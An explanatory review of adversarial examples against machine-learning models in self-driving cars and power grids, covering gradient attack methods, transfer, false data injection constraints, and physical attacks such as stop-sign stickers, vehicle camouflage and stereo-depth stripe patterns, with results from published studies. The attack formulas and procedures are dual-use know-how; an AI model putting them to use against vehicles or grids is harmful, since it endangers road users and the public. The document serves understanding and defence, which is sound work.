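# Adversarial vulnerability of AI in power grids and self-driving vehicles

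## What adversarial examples are and where vehicles and grids are exposed

A machine-learning model learns its task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A neural network that sorts photographs of road signs, for instance, adjusts its internal numbers until it labels its training photographs correctly, and it then usually does well on new ones. Adversarial vulnerability is a weakness of this kind of learning. An attacker can often cause a wrong output by altering an input slightly, in a way that people would overlook or think harmless. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

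Much of the research concerns image classifiers in the laboratory, where a wrong label harms nobody. Self-driving vehicles and power grids deserve separate attention because a model's output there can cause a car to brake or fail to brake, a generator to produce more power, or a circuit breaker to open. The danger of a wrong output depends on how directly it leads to physical action and whether an attacker can reach the model's inputs.

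### The definition

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. Write x for the original input, which to a computer is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, y for the correct output and f for the model. An adversarial example is an input x + d for which

f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Here d is the perturbation, the double bars denote its size, and ε is the perturbation budget. Szegedy and colleagues instead fixed a wrong label and searched for the smallest d that produced it, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, had correctly recognised a series of pictures but labelled them "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial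 Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted perturbation.

An attack is targeted if it is meant to produce a particular wrong output, and untargeted if any wrong output will do. The formula also applies to models that output a quantity rather than a label. A forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, for example, is wrong if it is off by more than the operator can absorb.

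The choice of measure matters as much as the size of ε. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) used the three most common measures for images. L0 counts the pixels that differ, regardless of how much. L2 is the straight-line distance, which stays small when many pixels change a little. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so a small limit on L∞ lets the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly.

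The definition excludes accidental errors and data poisoning. An accidental error occurs on an input nobody chose, as when low sun blinds a camera and the model misses a pedestrian. The distinction matters in practice because ordinary test accuracy measures how often a model fails on inputs as they happen to come, whereas an attacker looks for the input on which it fails. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples from which the model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, makes both distinctions. It leaves out design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and it sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur. Poisoning happens during training, while adversarial examples belong to "evasion", which happens after deployment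 and leaves the model unchanged. The taxonomy also sorts attacks by goal (to disrupt a service, to corrupt its outputs or to extract private information), and evasion falls under the corruption of outputs. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the finished model.

### Why small changes add up

A change too small to see can reverse a model's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that simple arithmetic is enough to produce such a change.

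Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. A positive score means "obstacle" and a negative score means "clear road". Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can change each input by 0.02. If the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, and together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0. Random noise of the same size also changes each product by 0.0002, but with a random sign, so most of the changes cancel and the typical shift in the score is √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02. An image with a score of 1.5 would keep its "obstacle" label under the noise but lose it under the attack.

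If a model has n inputs with weights of average size m, and an attacker changes each input by at most ε, a perturbation aligned with the weights can shift the output by εmn. Random noise of the same size shifts it by about εm√n, so the attacker's advantage over noise is √n. That advantage is a factor of 1,000 for a camera frame with a million values but only 10 for a grid model that reads a hundred measurements, and it is smaller still if the attacker controls only some of them. This is one reason not to apply results from images to grids without testing.

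Experiments confirm the arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Aligned changes of 0.25 per pixel, which leave the digits readable, raised the error rate to 99%. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to digits that people could hardly read them, and the network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial perturbations with roughly a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero. Passing a test with random sensor noise, however heavy, is therefore weak evidence that a system can resist an attacker.

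### Three methods of attack

In a neural network, the effect of each input depends on all the others, so an attacker cannot simply read that effect from the weights. Attackers usually use the gradient instead, which lists, for each input, how fast the model's error would grow if that input rose slightly. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

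The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. The attacker runs the input through the model, computes the loss J (a number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer), and calculates its gradient with respect to the input. Only the sign of each entry counts. The attacker moves each input by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss:

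d = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

This is exactly the aligned change for the linear model above. It only approximates that change for a deep network, but is often sufficient. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph.

In projected gradient descent, the attacker starts from a random point within the budget and repeatedly takes a small signed-gradient step, recomputing the gradient each time, until the loss stops rising. After each step, the attacker moves any input that has left the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as a search for the perturbation d, within an allowed set S, that maximises the loss. Because such a search could easily get stuck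 at a poor solution, they restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The final losses lay close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a model which withstands projected gradient descent will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. They did not prove it, and they allowed that isolated, much worse points might exist.

Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works instead of the worst one within a fixed budget. It minimises a sum of two terms,

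‖d‖ + c · g(x + d),

where g falls to zero or below exactly when the model chooses the attacker's target. Their preferred g compares raw scores, before the network converts them into probabilities: it takes the highest score among the other classes and subtracts the score of the target. A change of variables keeps every pixel within its valid range. The attacker then runs an optimiser, checks whether the target class has won, and adjusts the constant c by repeated halving of the search interval to find the smallest value that still succeeds. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, which is a great deal of computing next to the single step of the fast method.

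Defensive distillation, a hardening technique, had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. But Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which took more effort, succeeded against it on every image they tried, so a low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak.

### Why models have this weakness

Researchers disagree about the cause, and the disagreement bears on whether better data or larger models might make the problem go away.

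Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to linearity. Engineers build modern networks from nearly linear components because this makes them easier to train, so many small input changes can add up to a large change in output, much as they do in the simple linear model. The success of a one-step attack that assumes linearity supports this view. So does the finding that adversarial examples fill broad, connected regions along the attack direction, rather than the isolated pockets Szegedy and colleagues had pictured.

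A direct test went against the strict version of the theory. Many networks consist of a very large number of linear pieces joined together, and the strict version requires the original input and its adversarial example to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the path towards the adversarial example crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. Carlini and Wagner had measured the target's raw score along the straight line from original to adversarial example and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. The two results are compatible because a path can cross many pieces whose slopes are similar. Together they are consistent with the additive effect, but not with the claim that the network is literally linear around each input.

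The rival explanation attributes adversarial examples to the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function of the input, and call it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget, and non-robust if an attacker can cancel or reverse it. People recognise a cat by its ears and tail. Nothing in a model's training favours those features, so it may also learn faint patterns that predict "cat" just as well but that people never see.

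Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They perturbed each training picture until a standard model assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled; a picture of a dog, for example, might carry the label "cat". They trained a new model on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. Training on the original data gave 95.3% accuracy. The new model reached 63.3% when they picked the new labels at random and 43.7% when they shifted each class to a fixed other class, still far above the 10% of pure guessing. The 43.7% result is more telling because the visible content in that version consistently matched the wrong label. A model that relied on it would have failed the test, so the new model must have learned from the perturbations.

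If this is right, higher accuracy on ordinary data will not remove the weakness, because the model's accuracy depends partly on the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) addresses this gap by distinguishing "adversarial bugs", perturbations that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights without adding or removing any predictive feature. Ilyas and colleagues also tested only images, so their conclusion applies to voltage readings and load curves only by analogy.

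### What the attacker knows

All three methods need the gradient, so they require access to the model's internals. NIST's taxonomy defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider the white-box assumption very strong, but defend its use because it tests a system against the worst case. Their white-box category also includes adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the attack around it.

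Keeping a model secret protects it less than one might expect, because perturbations made for one model often work against another whose internals the attacker has never seen. This effect is called transfer. An attacker can query the target, train a substitute on its answers and use the substitute to make perturbations for the target. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between small networks that read handwritten digits. Examples made for a network with two layers of 200 units fooled that network every time and fooled a network with two layers of 100 units in 20.3% of cases. In the reverse direction, the rate was 6.6%. Stronger random noise fooled neither network. They also reported transfer between networks trained on sets with no examples in common.

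Both theories offer an explanation for why attacks transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation in the same direction harms them all. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the models learn the same non-robust features. They trained five network designs on their relabelled pictures, and attacks transferred most often to the designs that learned most from those pictures. By the same reasoning, a perturbation that exploits a quirk of one model's weights should transfer poorly. An attacker without access to the model therefore has a real but uncertain chance of success, which published white-box success rates overstate.

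### From sensor to action

*Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) describes a chain that cars and grids share. Sensors measure the physical world, a network carries the readings to a model, the model's output goes to a control component, and actuators change the physical world.

In a self-driving car, cameras record the scene, often together with radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception models find lanes, signs, vehicles and people in these data, and sensor fusion combines the results into one estimate of the surroundings. A prediction stage then estimates where other road users will move, a planner picks a path and a speed, and a controller turns these into steering, throttle and braking. Learned models dominate perception and are common in prediction. Some recent designs use a single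 network for most of the steps from image to driving decision. In the conventional design with separate stages, a misread frame must still pass through fusion, tracking over time and planning before the car does anything wrong.

In a grid, meters and substation instruments measure voltages, currents and power flows, and a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects the readings in a control room. State estimation turns these noisy readings into a consistent estimate of voltages and phase angles. Operators combine that estimate with forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine, check whether the grid would keep working after losing a line or a generator, and dispatch power plants accordingly. In *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) find proposals for learned models at nearly every stage, from load forecasting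 and fault location to state estimation and emergency control. Practical use is more uneven, and much of the grid's core calculation still relies on physical equations. The paper's examples of practical work include a toolbox based on decision trees (models that ask a sequence of yes-or-no questions) for assessing the security of the European transmission system, and a similar method that researchers validated on the Entergy system in New Orleans.

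The two sectors differ most in how an attacker gets in. A car's cameras record whatever light reaches them, so anyone at the roadside can alter the input, for example with stickers on a stop sign. Grid data mostly travel over networks that outsiders cannot write to directly, so an attacker must first compromise a meter, a communication link or a server. Wang and colleagues warn that this is getting easier as utilities connect old equipment with weak security to ordinary office networks. They nevertheless leave white-box attacks out of their survey because they consider them less feasible in real installations. An intruder who has gained access may also have simpler options than fooling a learned model. Zhang and colleagues cite the cyberattacks in Ukraine and Iran as proof that breaches happen, but those intruders did not need to fool one.

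The barrier is incomplete because some grid inputs originate outside the utility. Householders have physical access to their own smart meters, and forecasting models use weather data from external suppliers. Attackers can also change the power consumption that meters measure. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that malware could make the European grid lose synchronisation by altering the consumption of more than 2.5 million infected devices. That attack involves no adversarial example, but a smaller version would feed a forecasting model accurate readings of a manipulated load.

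"Near-identical" also means something different in each sector. For cars, the laboratory standard is a limit on pixel changes, often measured in L∞, which suits an attacker who can edit the digital image. An attacker with a printed sticker cannot control individual pixels. The sticker changes a small area heavily, and it must keep working as the car approaches and the light shifts. The altered scene then counts as near-identical if it looks plausible enough that a passer-by would take the sticker for graffiti or wear.

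A perturbation to grid measurements has to escape both the operator and the automatic detectors, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Each altered value must stay within the range its instrument can report and, ideally, within that instrument's normal noise. Because noise differs between instruments, a single ε for all inputs makes little sense. The values must also be consistent with one another. The power flowing into a substation equals the power flowing out plus what is consumed or lost there, so an attacker who falsifies one flow without adjusting its neighbours leaves a mismatch that state estimation may expose. False data injection, the falsifying of measurements to mislead the operator's state estimate, depends on meeting such constraints. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, the allowed set S for an image is usually a small box around the original, whereas for a grid it contains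 only changes that respect both the noise limits and the power flow equations.

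## How altered signs, patches and patterns mislead a car's cameras

Driving systems use object detectors, which identify the vehicles, people and signs in a camera image and estimate where each one is. Attackers can corrupt several parts of this output with paint, paper, cloth or light, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign.

### What a detector outputs

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, describe a detector as three steps. The first resizes the camera image and rescales its pixel values. The second, the feature extractor, turns the pixels into numbers that capture edges, textures and larger shapes. The third, the detection head, turns those numbers into a list of N entries,

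(bᵢ, cᵢ, sᵢ), for i = 1, …, N.

Here bᵢ is a bounding box (the rectangle predicted to contain the object), cᵢ is a class such as "car" or "stop sign", and sᵢ is a confidence score. The raw list usually contains many overlapping proposals for the same object. The software drops every proposal that scores below a fixed threshold, and where boxes of the same class overlap heavily, it keeps only the highest-scoring one. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, produce the list in a single pass, while two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then classify them.

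A hiding attack lowers the scores. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three proposals cover a parked car, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The attacker has to push all three below 0.5, because a single survivor keeps the car on the list. An appearing attack raises scores, and one proposal above the threshold is enough. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, express this aim as a loss that the attacker minimises:

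average over j of max(0, τ − sⱼ)².

Here τ is the threshold, sⱼ is proposal j's score for the sign the attacker wants the detector to output, and the average covers the proposals that overlap the attacker's pattern most. The loss reaches zero once all of their scores exceed τ. An attacker can also shift the box without changing the class or score, or falsify the distance to the object.

### Why a perturbation for one image fails on the road

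The perturbation that changed GoogLeNet's label altered each pixel by about one brightness step out of 256. A printer cannot reliably reproduce such a small difference, and a camera may not register it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists both problems as obstacles to a physical attack, along with the background. Digital attacks usually alter the whole picture, but an attacker cannot alter everything behind a road sign, and the background changes as the car moves.

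Of the viewing conditions, distance and angle change fastest as a car approaches a sign. To a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic, a stop sign 76 cm across is 76 pixels wide at 10 metres and 19 pixels wide at 40 metres. Each pixel in the distant view therefore averages a block of about 16 pixels from the near view. If the perturbation brightens some of those 16 pixels and darkens others, much of it cancels out.

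The remedy is to design the pattern for many views at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called their version expectation over transformations. Let t be one random change of view (a rotation, a change of distance, dimmer light, camera noise) and let T be the distribution from which the attacker draws such changes. The attacker then looks for the altered object x′ that maximises

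E[log P(y* | t(x′))] − λ · E[D(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn from T.

E denotes the average over all views. The first term is the average log-probability the model gives to the attacker's target label y*. The second is the average visible difference D between the altered and original object, weighted by the constant λ. The attacker can't compute these averages exactly, so must estimate them. At every optimisation step, Athalye and colleagues rendered a batch of 40 views of a three-dimensional object and averaged the gradients calculated through each one. Averaging keeps changes that help from most positions and tends to cancel those that help from only one.

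The researchers first applied the method to 1,000 flat pictures and tested each under 1,000 random changes. On average, the classifier chose the target label 96.4% of the time. For 200 rendered three-dimensional objects, the figure was 83.4%. The researchers then 3D-printed two objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and "turtle" in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 photographs and identified it correctly in 10.

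An attack generally needs a larger perturbation to work across a wider range of views. The average colour difference per pixel was about a hundred times greater for the three-dimensional objects than for the flat pictures. This partly explains why attacks in the street are so much easier to see than attacks on digital images.

### The stop-sign study

Eykholt and colleagues applied the same idea to road signs, in work that became the standard example of a physical attack. They did not trust simulated views alone, so they also photographed real signs at different distances, angles and light levels and optimised the perturbation over both sets. In the notation used so far, they minimised

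λ‖M · d‖ + R + E[J(f(x + A(M · d)), y*)].

M is a mask that confines the perturbation d to chosen areas of the sign, and R penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. A tilts and scales the perturbation to match the sign in each photograph x. J is the loss measured against the attacker's target label y*, so a small value means that the model f outputs that wrong label.

"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" reports attacks on two classifiers trained for the study. One distinguished 17 American signs with 91% accuracy. The other was trained on German signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones, and reached 95.7%. In the stationary tests, a camera photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the first classifier output "Speed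 Limit 45" at all 15 positions. Stickers that spelled out words in the style of graffiti produced the same output at 10 positions. Abstract stickers made the second classifier output "Speed Limit 80" at 12 positions.

For the field test, researchers mounted a smartphone on a car and drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 miles per hour, classifying every tenth frame of the video. The stickers produced the target label in 84.8% of the frames for the first classifier and 87.5% for the second. In the baseline test, an unaltered stop sign was classified correctly in every frame.

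The test conditions favoured the attacker. The attack was white-box, and both models only had to label a sign that a person had already cropped out of each frame. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the images more loosely, the targeted success rate fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second, although most or all of the labels were still wrong. A car must find the sign itself, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites several works in which such signs posed no danger to object detectors at the time. Later attacks did threaten detectors. The same review describes attacks on Faster R-CNN that used expectation over transformations, and Eykholt and colleagues adapted their own method to a YOLO detector.

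The stickers are easy to see up close, but Eykholt and colleagues shaped them like vandalism so that they would "hide in the human psyche". "Near-identical" here therefore means that the altered sign looks harmless to a human driver. The study tested only cameras, so it doesn't show whether drivers see such stickers as harmless.

### Hiding a vehicle from detectors the attacker has never seen

An attacker who does not know which detector a car uses needs a pattern that works on detectors it was not optimised against. Zhu and colleagues' method, AdvAD, optimises one patch against both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, assuming that a pattern that harms both exploits something they share. During training, AdvAD rotates, crops and recolours the images to imitate physical variation, and blanks out random parts of the patch so that its effect does not depend on a few pixels. A smoothness term discourages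 abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The patch sits in the middle of each object.

Even a blank patch in that position hides part of the object, so the fair comparison is with a plain patch of the same size. Zhu and colleagues report mean average precision, which rises when a detector finds real objects and falls when it reports false ones. They also trained patches on the other pairs of detectors, so each of the three was left out once. For each detector, the table compares a white patch with the patch trained on the other two, using everyday photographs from the MS-COCO collection.

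| Detector left out of training | White patch (%) | Optimised patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 53.75 | 28.15 |
| Faster R-CNN | 45.61 | 33.87 |
| SSD (one-stage) | 52.07 | 32.08 |

The attack therefore transfers between detectors, but far from completely. The adaptive weighting that balances the two detectors during training, which Zhu and colleagues present as a main contribution, contributes little to this transfer. Without it, precision rises by less than half a point on every detector. Removing the smoothness term has a larger effect, raising Faster R-CNN's precision from 29.27% to 37.81%.

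The physical evidence is more limited. Zhu and colleagues printed the patches, photographed them indoors and outdoors on vehicles and people, and published pictures of missed detections, but gave no success rate. They also did not ask people about the patches. A driver would certainly see a printed panel in the middle of a truck's side, but might well take it for advertising.

Patches are also limited because they face only one way. Many recent driving systems combine images from several cameras into a single map of the surroundings seen from above, called a bird's-eye view, and detect objects in that map. In simulation, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* that an earlier patch barely affected such a model, lowering average precision for the target car from 0.618 with normal paint to 0.601.

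Lyu and colleagues' own attack covers the whole car in camouflage. They render the same scene with the camouflaged car and with no car, and compare the two bird's-eye maps that the model computes. Then they adjust the camouflage to make the difference as small as possible, so that the model's internal map resembles that of an empty road. The car fills only about 3% of the map, so irrelevant differences elsewhere outweigh those the car causes. Precision stayed at 0.612 when they minimised the difference over the entire map, but fell to 0.191 when they minimised it only in the area around the car.

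That result is for BEVFormer-base, the model whose internals the researchers used. Precision also fell on four related models they had not used, from 0.721 to 0.285 on one but only from 0.514 to 0.381 on another. Because all four belong to the BEVFormer family, they are a mild test of whether the attack transfers to other models. Three models of a different design, which mark the area occupied by vehicles instead of drawing boxes, lost roughly half their accuracy. The effect also varied with position. In a separate test with 40 scenes for each position, precision from one direction was 0.001 at 40 metres but 0.641 at 15 metres, where the attack worked no better than ordinary paint.

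For the physical test, Lyu and colleagues printed the camouflage, stuck it to a full-size Audi and photographed the car from 150 positions with six cameras arranged as on a self-driving vehicle. They counted how often a model that had detected the normally painted car failed to detect the camouflaged one. The rate was 49.6% for BEVFormer-base and between 42.1% and 64.4% for three models they had not used in the design, two of which belong to a different family, BEVDet. This is stronger evidence than the simulation provides that the camouflage transfers to other models, though the models still detected the car about half the time.

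The attacker needs access to one bird's-eye-view model, a 3D model of the car and about 20 hours on a single graphics processor, but does not need to know the internals of the victim's model. The pattern fits only the shape of car it was designed for. A car covered in the pattern is conspicuous. Lyu and colleagues did not measure how people would react to it, but other drivers would have no reason to think the car was not there.

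*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack that changes the box's position instead of its score. Attackers normally use expectation over transformations to get the same wrong output from every angle, but here they want the output to change with the angle. As the camouflaged vehicle and the self-driving car move relative to each other, the car's cameras see the fixed camouflage from new directions, and the estimated 3D box drifts. In the paper's case study, the box was 0.31, then 0.63, then 0.91 metres out of place, as if the camouflaged vehicle were moving into the other car's path. The tests used recorded datasets and simulation, so it is still unknown whether printed camouflage could control the error this precisely.

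### Signs that only the detector recognises

In an appearing attack, the attacker can put the pattern on a billboard, the back of a van or a shirt, without touching an official sign. The detector must classify the pattern as a sign, but people must see it as something else. Researchers can measure how people perceive it.

Ma and colleagues built their patterns with a text-to-image model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the picture fits a written description. For a stop sign, they describe the usual shape and colour but replace the word "STOP" with, say, a painted ghost. The attacker passes the picture to a detector and works backwards from the result to adjust the starting noise rather than individual pixels. The loss combines the threshold formula given earlier with a measure of how well the picture fits the altered description, which keeps the lettering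 from returning. The model had been trained on too few Chinese speed limit signs for this to work directly, and only 14.6% of attempts succeeded in simulation. Starting from a picture of a real sign raised that to 82.5%.

Working with whole pictures rather than individual pixels seems to help an attack transfer to other detectors. In a simulated comparison of eight detectors, an earlier attack that adjusted pixels one by one succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was made for and at most 20.4% on any other. The stop sign that Ma and colleagues designed for YOLOv5 succeeded 82.7% of the time on average across all eight, though only 42% on one. They say they do not know why the patterns transfer so well.

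They then printed posters 60 cm square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles. The detector reported the intended false sign in 83.3% of frames overall. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night, while the false 5 km/h limit worked in more than 96% in all light conditions. YOLOv4, which was not used to design the posters, detected the false stop sign in 64% of frames on average and in 17% beyond 25 metres. The white-box version of the attack requires access to the internals of one detector, but the resulting posters can also fool other detectors, so an attacker does not need to know how the target works. Ma and colleagues also got two production cars to display false signs.

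In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought that the picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, so most people would not be misled as the detector was. Only 41% thought the image likely to appear in daily life, so the patterns are odd enough to attract attention, even if hardly anyone would guess their purpose. A second experiment, with 100 participants, suggests that the attack exploits a difference in how stop signs are recognised. People rely mainly on the word "STOP", whereas the detector depends more on the red octagon. When the image lacked the word, only 19% of people recognised a stop sign, while the detector still found one in 82% of cases. Removing the usual shape or colour instead reduced the detector's rate to 62% or 69%.

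If resemblance accounts for so much of the effect, an attacker may not need any optimisation. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dynamic Deception*, although it was not their main aim. They hid a stop-sign perturbation in a picture of a red camellia, using expectation over transformations and an extra term that penalises changes to the original flower. A shirt is much smaller than a stop sign, so they split the picture between two pedestrians. One walks slightly behind the other, and the two halves line up in the car's camera view.

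YOLOv5, the model used to make the pattern, identified the altered flower as a stop sign in 32.57% of cases and the plain flower in 0.66%. The alteration gave no such advantage against the actual target, Simlingo, a driving model that uses a language model to interpret camera images in the CARLA simulator. With two pedestrians walking alongside the car, Simlingo's output mentioned a stop sign an average of 22.3 times per run for the altered flower, 23.0 for the plain one and 13.0 for ordinary shirts. With no pedestrians in view the average was 6.0, probably because the model associates junctions with stop signs.

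Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues conclude that the attack transferred to Simlingo, but the altered flower produced no more mentions of a stop sign than the plain one. The car came to a full stop in five of ten runs with the altered flower and three of ten with the plain one, a difference that could be chance with so few runs. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the flower's colour and shape, and it is unclear how much the perturbation adds. The researchers needed no access to Simlingo's internals and matched only the likely camera settings. This is the least conspicuous of the camera attacks here, since almost anyone would think a flower on a shirt was harmless, but the evidence comes entirely from simulation.

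### Stripes that falsify distance

Some vehicles and robots judge distance with stereo cameras, a pair of lenses a short way apart. A nearby object shifts more between the left and right images than a distant one. If F is the focal length in pixels, B the spacing of the lenses and s the shift in pixels, the distance is

Z = F · B / s.

The software finds the shift s by sliding a small piece of one image across the other until it matches. On a regular pattern, several positions match equally well. With F = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, an object 10 metres away has a shift of 30 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels in the image, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels also match, which give distances of 15 and 7.5 metres.

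The University of Florida announced in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) that Sara Rampazzi's team found this weakness in several sensors, in conventional matching algorithms and in learned depth models. In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was. An attacker apparently needs little knowledge of the model, but would presumably need to know the camera's geometry to choose the size and direction of the error. People would see the pattern but have no reason to misjudge the distance. The announcement gives no success rates, and the full study is due at a security conference in November 2026.

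How small the pattern can be is less clear. The Florida team says that a small, well-placed one can suffice. According to *DepthVanish* (2025), simply repeating a pattern within a patch has almost no effect. A model estimated that such a patch was 7.1 metres away when the true distance was 7 metres. The estimate may stay accurate because the surroundings of a small patch still match in only one way. Both findings could be correct, because the arrangement of the pattern also matters. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) identifies repeated blocks, dense gaps and sharp edges as the important features. Its physical tests used a ground vehicle with cameras 1.8 metres high and 0.3 metres apart, which collected about 144 image pairs as it approached each patch. The vehicle had no laser sensor to measure the true distance, so the reference values were also estimated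 from images.

An attacker can also cover a whole vehicle with a deceptive texture. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes one, optimised over many viewpoints, that makes a car's surface appear to stereo cameras to be at the same depth as the background, so that the car blends into it. This attack hides the car by distorting estimates of its distance, and it takes far more preparation than stripes.

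Rampazzi points out that the stripe effect also occurs without an attacker, for instance on a fence. A manufacturer can therefore look for the fault by driving past fences and other regular patterns. Without an attacker, the error is accidental by the usual definition, and if the depth software is a conventional algorithm, it involves no learned model.

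## When a misread sign changes what the car does

Success rates for stickers, patches and posters usually measure model-level success, which is the share of individual camera frames in which the detector's output is wrong. System-level success means that the car does the wrong thing, such as driving over the stop line. A car approaching a stop sign at 35 miles per hour records dozens of frames, and its software combines them before the car brakes, so an attack can fool the detector in most frames without changing the car's behaviour.

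### Tracking and braking distance

The detector passes its output to a tracker, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame. A typical tracker starts a track once the detector has found the object in H consecutive frames and deletes the track after R consecutive misses. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, uses H = 4 and R = 6. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. The chance that the detector misses the sign in all of six given frames is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so the track will probably not last long. If the attack hides the sign in only 10% of frames, the chance is one in a million. With R = 40, a setting from the research literature, even the 90% attack has a 1.5% chance of hiding the sign in all of 40 given frames.

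The planner treats the sign as present and prepares to stop as long as the track exists. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on AI in autonomous driving, describes this effect in a simulated car. The stop-sign attacks worked well at close range, but the car kept deciding to stop because the track it had formed from farther away was still active.

The distance at which the car first detects the sign also matters. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 35 miles per hour (15.6 metres per second) and firm braking of 6 m/s², that is about 20 metres. If the car first detects the sign 15 metres away, it cannot stop in time.

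Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how these steps work together. They printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns meant to hide the signs from detectors. They filmed the signs along a normal approach from 45 metres to 4 metres, and recorded how often four detectors found the signs in each of nine distance bands. In a driving simulator, they then dropped detections at random to match the measured rates, and passed the rest to a tracker, Apollo's planner and a standard controller. The five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, but the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

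One of the attacks, known as SIB, hid the sign from the detector YOLOv3 in 53% of frames overall, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so it had a stable track of the sign in time to do so.

The highest model-level rate, 71%, also overstates the attack's effect. It came from testing RP2, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues adapted to detectors, against YOLOv2. The figure averages all nine distance bands, including the five beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 never detected even an unaltered sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the plain one.

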